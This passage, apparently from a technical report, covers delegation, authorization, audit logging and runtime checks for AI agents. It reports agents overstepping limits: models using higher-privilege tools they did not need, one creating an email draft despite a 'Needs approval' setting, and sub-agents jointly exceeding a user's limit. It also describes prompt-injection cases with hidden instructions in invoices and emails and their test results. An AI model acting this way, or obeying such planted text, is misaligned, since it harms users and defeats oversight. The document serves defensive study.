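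When the reader calls the mail API, the API can verify that the company's server signed the token, that the token is for this API and hasn't expired, and that the reader may read mail for Maria. The token also lists the assistant as an earlier actor. But RFC 8693 makes earlier actors informational only, so the API must not use them to decide on access. The API also can't check independently that the assistant requested this search, and relies on the authorization server for the whole history.

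Even a correct chain can lose some of the limits Maria set, and others are never recorded in it. She asked for last month's supplier invoices, but the scope is "read mail", so the reader can also open her messages from the bank. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can carry finer details if the receiving service understands them.

Agents can also exceed a limit in total even when each token complies with it. Suppose Maria allows the assistant to send one message. It starts three sub-agents and gives each a token for one message. Each token can pass the mail API's check, and Maria's accountant may get three emails. If the tokens were for payments instead, the sub-agents could spend three times Maria's limit. Token exchange narrows authority one step at a time, and Kalyanasundaram lists bounding the cumulative authority of a long or changing chain as an open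 problem.

The most complete loss happens when someone replaces the chain with an unrelated credential. Suppose the reader saves the totals in an accounting system where nobody has set up token exchange, so the reader uses its own standing account. The accounting system receives a valid token from a known agent, but the token doesn't name Maria, so the system can't check whether she is allowed to change the accounts.

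### What each proposal adds

Several proposals repair parts of this chain. The simplest gap is in the consent screen, which normally names an application rather than the particular agent Maria wants to approve. A 2025 draft, *OAuth on behalf of users for AI agents*, adds the agent's identifier to the consent request. The agent must then prove its identity before the platform can collect the token, which names both Maria and the agent.

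Inside a company, a single request may pass through a dozen services, and the later ones often receive only a general token. Transaction Tokens replace that general token when the request enters the company's systems. Each one lasts a few minutes and describes one transaction, including the user and details such as "invoices from October". Services pass the token on but can't change its details without invalidating the signature. NIST describes the aim as carrying the authorization context along chains of people and agents, so that each delegation narrows the authority. These tokens are valid only within one trust domain, usually a single organisation, so if an outside company hosts Maria's mail, they don't protect the platform's requests to that company.

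The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant connects applications that trust the same company login. When an assistant needs data from the company's sales system, the login service issues a signed statement identifying the employee and the assistant's application. The sales system's authorization server accepts that statement and issues its own token. Administrators can then see and control the connection centrally, and employees don't have to approve every pair of applications. The statement identifies the application, so by itself it doesn't describe a chain of sub-agents.

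Identifying the agent is also difficult. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person delegated. Thousands of processes may run the same configuration at once. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), a set of IETF drafts, covers the running process and extends SPIFFE's approach across different systems. OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) would add standard claims about an agent's model, provider, instance and delegation chain to the tokens that already describe users. A service receiving these tokens could then refuse agents from unknown providers, but it would have to trust whoever issued the claims.

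Academic designs go further. In early 2025, Tobin South, who later led the OpenID white paper, and his colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, in which a signed token links a user's identity to an agent's and limits what the agent may do. They also suggested translating limits written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. In SAGA, also from 2025, users register their agents with a central provider and choose which other agents may contact them. An agent needs a limited token before it can talk to another agent. SAGA therefore adds a central party that everyone has to trust.

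The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from 2026, makes narrowing part of the credential. Each agent in a chain can add a signed restriction, but it can't remove earlier ones. If P₀ is the original permission and C₁ to Cₙ are the restrictions, the last agent holds

Pₙ = P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

A service can verify the whole chain with the first issuer's public key, without contacting an authorization server. This check enforces the condition that RFC 8693 leaves to policy. The assistant can still make three copies of a credential for one message, because each copy satisfies the formula.

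| Proposal | Gap it fills | Status | Measured overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth on behalf of users for AI agents | Consent that names the agent | Individual draft sent to the IETF in 2025 | None in the draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Keeping the user and purpose fixed inside one organisation | IETF working-group draft; NIST described it as work in progress in August 2026 | None in the draft |
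| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access between applications under one company login | IETF working-group draft; "emerging" according to NIST in August 2026 | None in the draft |
| WIMSE | Identity for programs across systems | IETF working-group drafts; "emerging" according to NIST in August 2026 | None in the drafts |
| OIDC-A | A standard description of the agent | Independent proposal, 2025 | None in the proposal |
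| Authenticated delegation | A signed link between user and agent | Academic framework, 2025 | None in the proposal |
| SAGA | User control over which agents communicate | Academic prototype, 2025 | Minimal, according to its designers |
| AIP | Narrowing that later agents can't undo | Prototype, 2026 | About 2 milliseconds in one multi-agent test, less than 0.1% of the run |

The percentage for AIP is small mainly because models take seconds to answer. Speed is unlikely to be a major factor in choosing between these proposals. Support from the receiving services matters much more, because a mail provider that ignores the actor claim won't record it in its log.

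### Extending the standards or replacing them

South, NIST and Kalyanasundaram would build on OAuth and related standards. Kalyanasundaram argues that engineers have spent twenty years hardening these standards and should invent a new mechanism only when the existing ones can't meet a requirement. Kalyanasundaram works at WSO2, which sells identity software built on those standards and would benefit if others adopted this view.

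Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must build identity systems for agents from first principles rather than relax or extend systems made for people. In their view, OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks multi-step chaining, and more engineering alone won't close the remaining gaps. The Kantara Initiative, which works on digital identity, reached a similar view about risk assessment. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, its discussion group had planned to extend its existing framework to agents but found that it needed a separate one. The new framework is a catalogue of risks, however, and an organisation can need new risk categories without needing new protocols.

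The existing standards handle Maria's chain fairly well inside one company. One server issues both tokens, records both agents and can refuse to widen the scope. Otsuka and colleagues' verdict on multi-step chains is a little harsh here, since RFC 8693 can record several actors, but they are right that recording the actors is different from letting the final service verify each step.

Now suppose the accountant's firm runs the invoice reader and an outside company hosts the mail. The mail provider doesn't know the reader or the authorization server that issued the reader's identity. The organisations can agree in advance to trust each other's servers, but n organisations may need up to n(n−1)/2 such agreements, which is 45 for ten organisations and 4,950 for a hundred. South acknowledges that the present framework may be inadequate in such cases.

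Kalyanasundaram proposes a verifiable credential for this case. The accountant's firm signs a statement listing the reader's identifier, its responsible owner, its permissions and an expiry date. The reader shows the statement to the mail provider, which looks up the firm's public key and checks the signature without contacting the firm. This introduces the reader to the mail provider, but Maria still has to delegate access to her mailbox, and the firm can't sign that delegation on her behalf. A chained credential such as AIP's could carry her delegation if the mail provider accepted it.

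New foundations introduce three problems that Kalyanasundaram lists as open. Someone has to maintain the mail provider's list of firms whose signatures it accepts. If an intruder takes over the reader, the firm must tell every service that might see the credential, although those services don't normally contact the firm. Someone also has to protect the reader's keys.

A platform within one company therefore has little reason to wait for a new system. The critics have a better case across organisations, but much of what is missing there is agreement about whom to trust, which better cryptography doesn't provide. Neither side has a general solution to the problem of three tokens for one message.

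The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "identity" differently. Otsuka and colleagues define it as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do, so under their definition an agent that misbehaves has an identity problem. Someone who uses "identity" to mean the name in a token would call the same misbehavior an authorization or safety problem.

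### The NCCoE project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to try out such standards in working systems. Booth and colleagues asked in the center's concept paper how agents should handle delegation on behalf of users and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026.

According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI. The centre was still using feedback to decide the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the best way to address the problem. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, likewise called the demonstration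 project "planned".

Biometric Update reports that Galluzzo described the feedback at an earlier conference. Commenters named protocols and tools for tracing delegated actions across boundaries, including SPIFFE and WIMSE. NIST wants to start with baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people, and establishing the delegation. It has decided to cover consumer services as well as enterprises.

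Another NIST summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), covers responses to a separate request about agent security in general. Those commenters widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting, which gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) came out in October. According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The tenets will guide the NCCoE's demonstrations, and the final product will be a practice guide with example systems and build details.

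SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, asked the NCCoE to compare OAuth delegation with models in which the credential itself carries the permission. SpruceID has a commercial interest in this comparison, but it would also be the most useful experiment for settling the dispute. The NCCoE could run the same delegation chain across two organisations under both designs and publish what the last service could verify in each case.

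The standards are also ahead of what companies have installed. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that users and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems whose deployments are still maturing. For example, an operator that plans around Transaction Tokens may find that none of the services it depends on accepts them yet.

### A valid identity and an unwanted action

Suppose every part of the chain works, and then the assistant reads the invoice with the hidden instruction to forward messages about bank details. The mail service writes:

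```
09:15:03 user=maria actor=office-assistant grant=g-581 action=mail.forward to=outside-address result=ok
```

Every field is correct. The record shows who acted and under what authority, but Maria never wanted the message forwarded.

Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 guide by six national cyber agencies, which gives the example of an agent with too many privileges that is tricked into acting under a trusted identity. The resulting audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". An analyst who searches them for unknown users or invalid tokens will find none.

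Stronger authentication doesn't help with this. Biometric Update reports that the identity company iProov is particularly concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action. A passkey can show that Maria signed in that morning, but to show that she approved this email, it would have to cover the recipient and the message, as in the SUDP design.

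Willison described a 2025 attack through the GitHub tool, and Kalyanasundaram argues that least privilege and single-purpose tokens would have weakened it. This is plausible, but the protection comes from the narrow permission. An assistant with a perfectly verified identity and access to every private repository would still have leaked private code. NIST's tenets reflect this. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together.

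Binding still helps after an attack. Once the company learns of the forwarded message, it can find everything else the assistant did under grant g-581 and withdraw that grant without locking Maria out of her mailbox.

### Agents inside a logged-in browser

A browser agent operates websites as a person would, by reading the page, clicking and typing. Suppose Maria logs in to her supplier's shop, and the shop gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. She then asks the agent to reorder paper. The browser attaches the cookie to every request to the shop, whether Maria or the agent clicked the button.

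The shop therefore receives no actor, delegated scope or separate expiry time. The agent can do whatever the session allows, which may include changing the delivery address or opening old invoices. South writes that agents controlling visual interfaces bypass all traditional API-based authorization controls. The token proposals above help only if the shop offers a way to present a token.

The platform can keep its own record of the agent's clicks, but only for agents it runs. If Maria installed the agent as a browser extension, her company may not know it exists. Coding agents that run under a developer's local account have much the same problem.

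The most practical remedy is to give the agent a separate login. Many business services let an account holder add a second user with fewer rights, and the agent can use that account in its own browser profile. The shop then logs the agent's actions under a different user and can refuse to let that user change the address. For services that allow only one account per customer, the agent could prepare the order and leave Maria to place it.

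Websites could also require agents to identify themselves. South expects this to require robust authentication of web agents, and warns that sites may otherwise lock down the open web. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is studying authenticators for agents that are bound to a user's identity. In August, NIST described this work as in its early phases. The work would help only with agents that cooperate, because an agent that already holds Maria's session has no technical need to identify itself.

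This weakness has legal consequences when money is involved. Biometric Update reports that the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, speaking at the same conference as Galluzzo, said current US protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules. Delegation law also exists, but it developed around human representatives such as estate agents. In those disputes, people compare evidence about the transaction with the relevant laws and policies, and a shop that saw only Maria's cookie has very little evidence to offer.

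### What an audit record must hold

Kalyanasundaram's basic record of each action lists who or what acted, on whose behalf, when and against which resource. For tool calls, it also includes the parameters and result. Two industry coalitions also called for records of how identities were bound, what the delegation allowed and the context of the transaction, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

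These fields would identify the assistant that forwarded Maria's mail, but they wouldn't explain why it did so. For that, the platform also needs her original request and a list of the outside text that the model had read before it chose the action. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example from Maria's case | What an investigator can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and sign-in | Maria, passkey, 08:55 | Whose authority the agent used |
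| Agent, version and instance | Office assistant, version 12, instance 4f2 | Which software acted, with which instructions |
| Delegation chain | Maria to the assistant; no sub-agent for this action | How authority reached the acting agent |
| Grant and limits | g-581: read and send mail until 09:20 | Whether the action was within its limits |
| Original request | Find last month's invoices and send the totals | Whether the action served the task |
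| Tool, inputs and resource | Forward four messages to an outside address | What the agent tried to do |
| Outside text already read | Eleven messages, one from a new supplier | What may have influenced the model |
| Decision and result | Allowed by the rule for sending mail; sent | Which control let the action through |
| Time and transaction number | 09:15:03, t-9920 | Which records at other services belong to the same action |

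With this record, an investigator can see that the assistant read the new supplier's invoice, then forwarded messages that Maria's request didn't mention. The investigator would know to open the invoice first, although the order of events doesn't prove that the invoice caused the forwarding.

The record should contain an identifier for the token, never the token itself. Because the record may also include private messages, the platform can store references to them and keep their text under stricter access controls.

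NIST's tenets call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. A common method adds to each record a hash that depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

If someone changes an old record, its hash and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the platform should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that its agents' credentials can't reach.

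An agent's explanation of its actions shouldn't count as an audit record. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, advises investigators to rely on the receiving system's log and treat the agent's account as a claim to check. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, but the advice is sound because a hijacked or mistaken agent may misreport what it did.

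Comparing the receiving service's log with the platform's also helps. If the mail service recorded a request under grant g-581 that the platform never logged, either the platform's logging failed or someone used the token outside the platform.

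## Limiting authority to the task, and deciding when to ask a person

The assistant that forwarded Maria's bank messages stayed within its permissions, which let it read and send mail until 09:20. Maria meant to permit something much narrower, roughly "send this summary to my accountant, once".

An ordinary OAuth scope can't limit an agent's authority to a particular task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls, or an expiry when the task is done. Defining narrower scopes isn't practical either, since a mail provider would need a separate one for every recipient and every message.

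### Writing "this summary to Alice" into a request

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that NIST mentioned, can carry such limits. The IETF standardised the format in 2023 as RFC 9396. The client sends the authorization server a list of structured objects alongside or instead of scopes. Each object has a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. For Maria's summary, the request might include:

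```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "single-message",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "alice@accountant.example",
  "content_hash": "9f2c...",
  "max_uses": 1
}]
```

The field "actions" comes from the standard. The type and the other fields are invented, and the mail provider would have to define and support something like them. The authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise. If it recognises the type, it can show Maria the limits, and if she agrees, it issues a token that carries them. The mail API then compares each request with those limits.

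| Request | Token with "may send mail" | Token with the details above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the summary to Alice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send it to Alice again | Allowed | Refused |
| Send it to another address | Allowed | Refused |
| Send Alice the bank messages | Allowed | Refused |

The hash fixes the exact text, so the assistant can't make this request until it has written the summary. It therefore needs permission to read the invoices first and permission to send later. Maria has to answer a second question, but by then she has a draft to look at. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a token's contents can't change after the server issues it, so any change of plan requires another request.

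Some tasks depend on facts that nobody knows at the start. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the agent learns the amount only after it reads the balance. The paper proposes treating the user's sentence as the authorization. The bank would permit only the calls that the sentence implies, and no permission would remain afterwards. This removes the consent screen, but the bank then needs a reliable way to work out what a sentence implies.

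Someone also has to fill in the fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the unsolved problem is how to turn a task in ordinary language into limits a machine can enforce, and that the token format matters less. This seems right, since Maria will not write those limits in JSON before each request.

### Deriving the limits from the task

According to Zhou and Zhang, the system by El Helou and colleagues (2025) issues tokens with the scopes whose meaning best fits the task. "Find invoices and send the totals" is close to "read mail" and "send mail" but not to "delete mail", so the assistant would get the first two. The method can only choose among existing scopes, so it can't produce the limit to Alice. A scope that fits closely may also allow more than the task needs, as when "Clean up my inbox" is matched to deletion although archiving would be enough.

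MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan. It arranges scopes by containment, so that "full mailbox access" sits above "read mail", and uses an integer program to select the permissions. A simplified version looks like this:

minimise Σ cₛxₛ, such that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

Here xₛ is 1 if the system chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and cₛ is a penalty that rises with the scope's power. If the penalties are, for example, 2 for reading mail, 3 for sending it and 10 for full access, a plan that searches and sends mail gets the two narrow scopes, because their total penalty of 5 is lower than the 10 for full access.

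The result depends on how well the costs are chosen. Suppose an API will list Maria's contacts for a token with either "read contacts" or "read calendar". Neither scope contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which one to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with its cost model and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. If two answers tie, the agent may get whichever one the solver happens to return.

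Conseca can set limits on the arguments of a call as well as the type of call. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe how it works:

1. The user submits a task.
2. A language model receives the task, the tool documentation and some trusted context, such as the user's name and known email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files.
3. The model writes a policy for this task, with a rule for each tool and a reason for each rule.
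4. Ordinary code checks every call the agent proposes against the policy. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on a Linux machine with ten simulated users and 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. They ran the tasks five times under each of four policies.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
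| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column shows the results of a test with a planted email that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

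This is encouraging, but it is a small early test with one planted message and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. The fixed policies were also crude. A company could write a better one in an afternoon, such as one that allows mail only to colleagues and known customers. The planted email would have passed that rule too, because it named a colleague.

### What goes wrong when a model writes the limits

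The exception in Conseca's test illustrates a general problem. If a user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", the right policy depends on what the email requests, but showing the email to the model that writes the policy would expose that model to prompt injection. The model therefore has to guess what to allow, and the policy will let injected instructions through if it is too loose or block the manager's if it is too strict.

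A model can also write a rule that doesn't match its own explanation. Tsai and Bagdasarian show a policy for answering urgent work emails. According to the explanation, the recipient must be a user on the list, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. The pattern also appears to have no end marker, in which case an address at "work.com.example.net" would pass. The subject must contain "urgent", so the agent couldn't reply to an urgent message titled "Server down". Ordinary code enforces the policy exactly as written, so it repeats these mistakes every time. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that rules and explanations agree, which is hard to arrange for a policy that exists for one task.

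*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes the model writing the policy is safe, and that a hijacked agent may guess what the policy allows, then propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that checking actions one at a time has the second weakness, since an agent could flood an inbox with emails that are each harmless.

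One partial remedy is to set the limits before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. Before any text from the code repository is available, a model predicts which permissions the task will need, and the host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, it proposes how much authority to pass on, but the sub-agent can only receive a share of what the ceiling allows. An injected instruction can still lead the agent to misuse permissions under the ceiling.

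Training may make the proposals themselves narrower. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent had to decide whether satellite images and survey data justified a boundary change. It divided the work among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each analyst access to fewer tools and folders than the untrained version did, and still finished the task. One case is little evidence of how often the trained model would leave out something necessary.

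A person can also review the rules the model writes, as South and his colleagues suggested. Their paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), distinguishes limits on what the agent may do from limits on which resources it may touch. Ibrahim and Li consider resource limits more practical for agents, because nobody can list every action in advance. Their example is an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. Maria could check a rule like that quickly, but she'd probably struggle with Conseca's patterns.

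### Choosing a plan before asking for more

MiniScope can find exactly the permissions a plan needs, but the plan may be needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses its plan.

An assistant that prepares a report from approved records could process them locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both reports would be good enough. The hosted plan may need every permission it requests, but the task doesn't require the extra disclosure. If the assistant presents only the hosted plan, the user will think the task requires that disclosure.

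In their notation, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, G is the set available under the current grant, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If the grant covers reading approved records, running local code and sending the report, the local plan fits inside G but the hosted one doesn't. The agent should only propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify if no adequate plan fits.

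One complication is that the agent may have to look around before it knows which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting it limited access to explore. Another is that some plans have no natural ranking, as when one reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive data outside. In such cases, they would show the user the trade-off.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Prudentia, an agent that takes security rules into account when planning. It builds on an earlier system called Fides. Both label data as trusted or untrusted and keep untrusted text in variables, which are named containers that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the model opens one, its later decisions count as untrusted, and most consequential actions then need a person's approval. Unlike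 Fides, Prudentia includes these rules in the model's instructions and requires the model to justify opening a variable before it does so.

They compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no human intervention |
| --- | --- |
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
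| Basic agent with data labels | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human interventions across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but it finished slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Kolluri and colleagues count interventions only on completed tasks, so a small part of the reduction may come from the tasks that Prudentia failed.

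On a second benchmark, which uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, injected text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers wrote, whereas Maria's assistant has to read the invoices.

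Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without real users. They counted how often the agent would have asked a person, and assumed that the person would approve the legitimate requests and stop the malicious ones. The results are good evidence that planning reduces the number of questions, but the tests did not measure how well people answer them.

### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

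If agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that would do the job, operators could worry less about giving them access to more powerful ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using a set of 544 simulated scenarios called ToolPrivBench. Each scenario offers the agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task. The agent has five turns, and the lower-privilege tools sometimes fail with a temporary fault, such as a connection error, that more privilege wouldn't fix.

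Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2 chose higher-privilege tools much more often after lower-privilege ones had failed. It chose one straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so after one failure in 13 scenarios and after two in 35. This is a bad tendency in an agent that has found a credential it doesn't need for the task.

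Ordinary safety training didn't reduce the unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests. One model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low privileges and retry before escalating helped, though less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%.

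The scenarios are artificial, and the reviewers discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, though such cases are common in real tool lists. Newer models may also do better, but even the lowest rates are too high for the agent's choice to serve as a control. The platform should leave administrator tools out of any session whose task doesn't need them, so that the agent can't choose them.

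### What to ask a person, and when

Even a well-chosen grant leaves some decisions to a person, and the platform has to specify which ones. Suppose an employee gives an agent 20 tasks a day, and each takes 40 tool calls. If she has to approve every call, she gets 800 prompts a day, which take about 67 minutes at five seconds each. If she approves one plan per task instead, she gets 20 prompts, which take 20 minutes at a minute each.

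The 800 prompts show her every action, but only one at a time. She sees "open file", "copy text" and "send message" minutes apart, and may not notice that the message contains the text from the file. By the three-hundredth prompt, she is probably no longer reading them.

The 20 plans are short enough to read, but she approves them before the agent has seen any data. The plan "Read the invoices and email the totals to Alice" doesn't show whether an invoice contains a hidden instruction, and she can't check totals that don't exist yet. Her approval protects her only if something compares the agent's later calls with the plan.

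Combining the two seems better. She approves the plan, and the platform allows calls that fit it and asks her again when a call goes beyond it. If one call in a hundred goes beyond the plan, she gets 8 more prompts, or 28 in total.

Zhou and Zhang's distinction between informing a decision and granting authority helps to decide when those extra prompts are needed. Looking up Alice's address only settles a choice that the grant already allows, so it needs no new approval. Copying in a new recipient, Bob, would expand the grant, so someone entitled to do that has to agree. For Maria's assistant, the rules might be:

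| Situation | Ask Maria? | What she should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading last month's invoices | No | Nothing; the platform logs it |
| Sending the summary to Alice | Once, when the draft is ready | The address and the full text |
| An invoice asks for a copy to Bob | Refuse, and tell her | Who asked, and in which message |
| The agent wants access to the accounting system | Yes | The extra access, and whether a less intrusive way exists |
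| Deleting a supplier's record | Yes, just before it happens | The exact record, and whether anyone can restore it |

A platform can also ask the user to approve data instead of individual actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email as trustworthy and then carry out all ten, whereas an agent without this option would ask ten times. But if one item is malicious and the user only skimmed the list, her endorsement covers that item too.

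Reusing approvals reduces the number of prompts. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover all the calls that carry out a decision, as long as the approval's conditions still hold. Maria's approval of the summary should cover a retry after a network error, provided the first attempt didn't go through, but not a new draft or another recipient. When an agent summarises its earlier work, it has to include these limits, since "Maria approved the email" is much broader than what she approved.

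### How people decide

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals reduce the work of setting permissions, twelve enforce them by predictable means, and eleven define them formally, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learn from users' choices but don't let users undo what was learned.

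The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission and gave them no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users could only turn it on for all tools at once. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

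The finding about Claude's setting is probably the most worrying. A user who sees "Needs approval" will assume that the agent won't act without her approval, so she may watch it less closely.

Michael and Roesner studied interfaces, not users. They base their claim that people stop reading on earlier research on privacy fatigue, which found that overwhelmed people ignore warnings or grant too much. Tsai and Bagdasarian draw on similar work on phone permissions. Agents are probably no exception, since they can generate far more prompts than a phone does, but an operator can't infer from evidence about phone apps how many prompts a day are too many.

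More recent work aims to relieve users of routine decisions. Janus (Brigham and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment for comparing the security and usability of permission designs. It first applies the user's standing rules, then passes any call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. Yan (2026) studies policies in which users choose "allow", "ask" or "deny" according to an action's consequences. Wu and colleagues (2026) use a limited number of a user's past choices to predict whether that user would share a piece of data.

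Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether such predictions are safe, because some errors do much more harm than others. A predictor that was right 95% of the time, to take an invented figure, would still get 40 of the day's 800 calls wrong. If all 40 were unnecessary questions, the user would lose a few minutes, but a single wrongly allowed action could send a client's file to a stranger. An operator should therefore count wrongly allowed actions separately and not let predictions decide whether to allow irreversible ones. Predictions also reflect the user's past choices, which may have been the result of fatigue.

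### When approval is worth the interruption

Human approval is most justified for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Someone who is asked once a month to approve deleting a production database will probably read the request. Tsai and Bagdasarian designed their system to reduce confirmation prompts, but they still expect developers to use them for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. Kolluri and colleagues note that the data labels in their defence can stop an outsider's text from steering the agent, but don't stop the agent from misunderstanding the user. A person might notice that misunderstanding.

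Approval also establishes who is responsible. Some rules require a named person, not an automatic check, to authorise a payment or a medical order. But this works only if the person could judge what she approved. If Maria taps "allow" on a prompt that reads "mail.send: continue?", the log will contain her name but no evidence that she made a decision. The platform should keep the exact text it showed her, so an investigator can tell whether she had a fair chance to refuse.

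Approval is a weak defence for routine actions, because the agent asks often and the right answer is nearly always yes. An attacker needs only one careless approval and may be able to influence the wording of the approval prompt. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of prompts that resist such attacks to future work, but suggest displaying where the data came from and whether it is trusted. For routine calls, a narrow grant of permissions protects better than a prompt because it works the same way on every call.

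## Constraining what the agent does while it runs

A narrow grant limits an agent only if something checks each action against it. The model is a poor choice for this check, because text that misleads it about its task can also mislead it about its limits. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini not to leak data, then asked it to summarise a document containing a demand for secret files, supposedly for a compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

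When separate software checked each action against written rules, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed a harmless task every time. The checks raised the average time per run from 5.3 to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that a component outside the model checks every protected operation before it takes effect. The hard part is covering every route to an operation. For example, a check on the mail tool achieves little if the agent can also run a script that connects to the mail provider directly.

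Whether the agent has such a way around often depends on where the credential is kept. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for agents' actions, warns that the gate isn't independent if the agent has unrestricted access to the credential behind it. A credential broker solves this for the tokens it holds, because the agent can't make a call with them except through the broker.

Palumbo and colleagues add a second requirement, faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the check must match what happened. If a supplier uploads a file to a company folder and the monitor records it as the company's own, a rule about untrusted files will fail even though the check ran. Their monitor is guaranteed to enforce a policy only if it meets both requirements, and they list gaps in its coverage. For example, it attaches to the functions that agent software uses to call tools and send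 web requests, so it misses a script that opens a raw network connection.

A single check at the start of an action may also be too early. Zhou and Zhang point out that one agent action can trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services.

### One tool call, from proposal to decision

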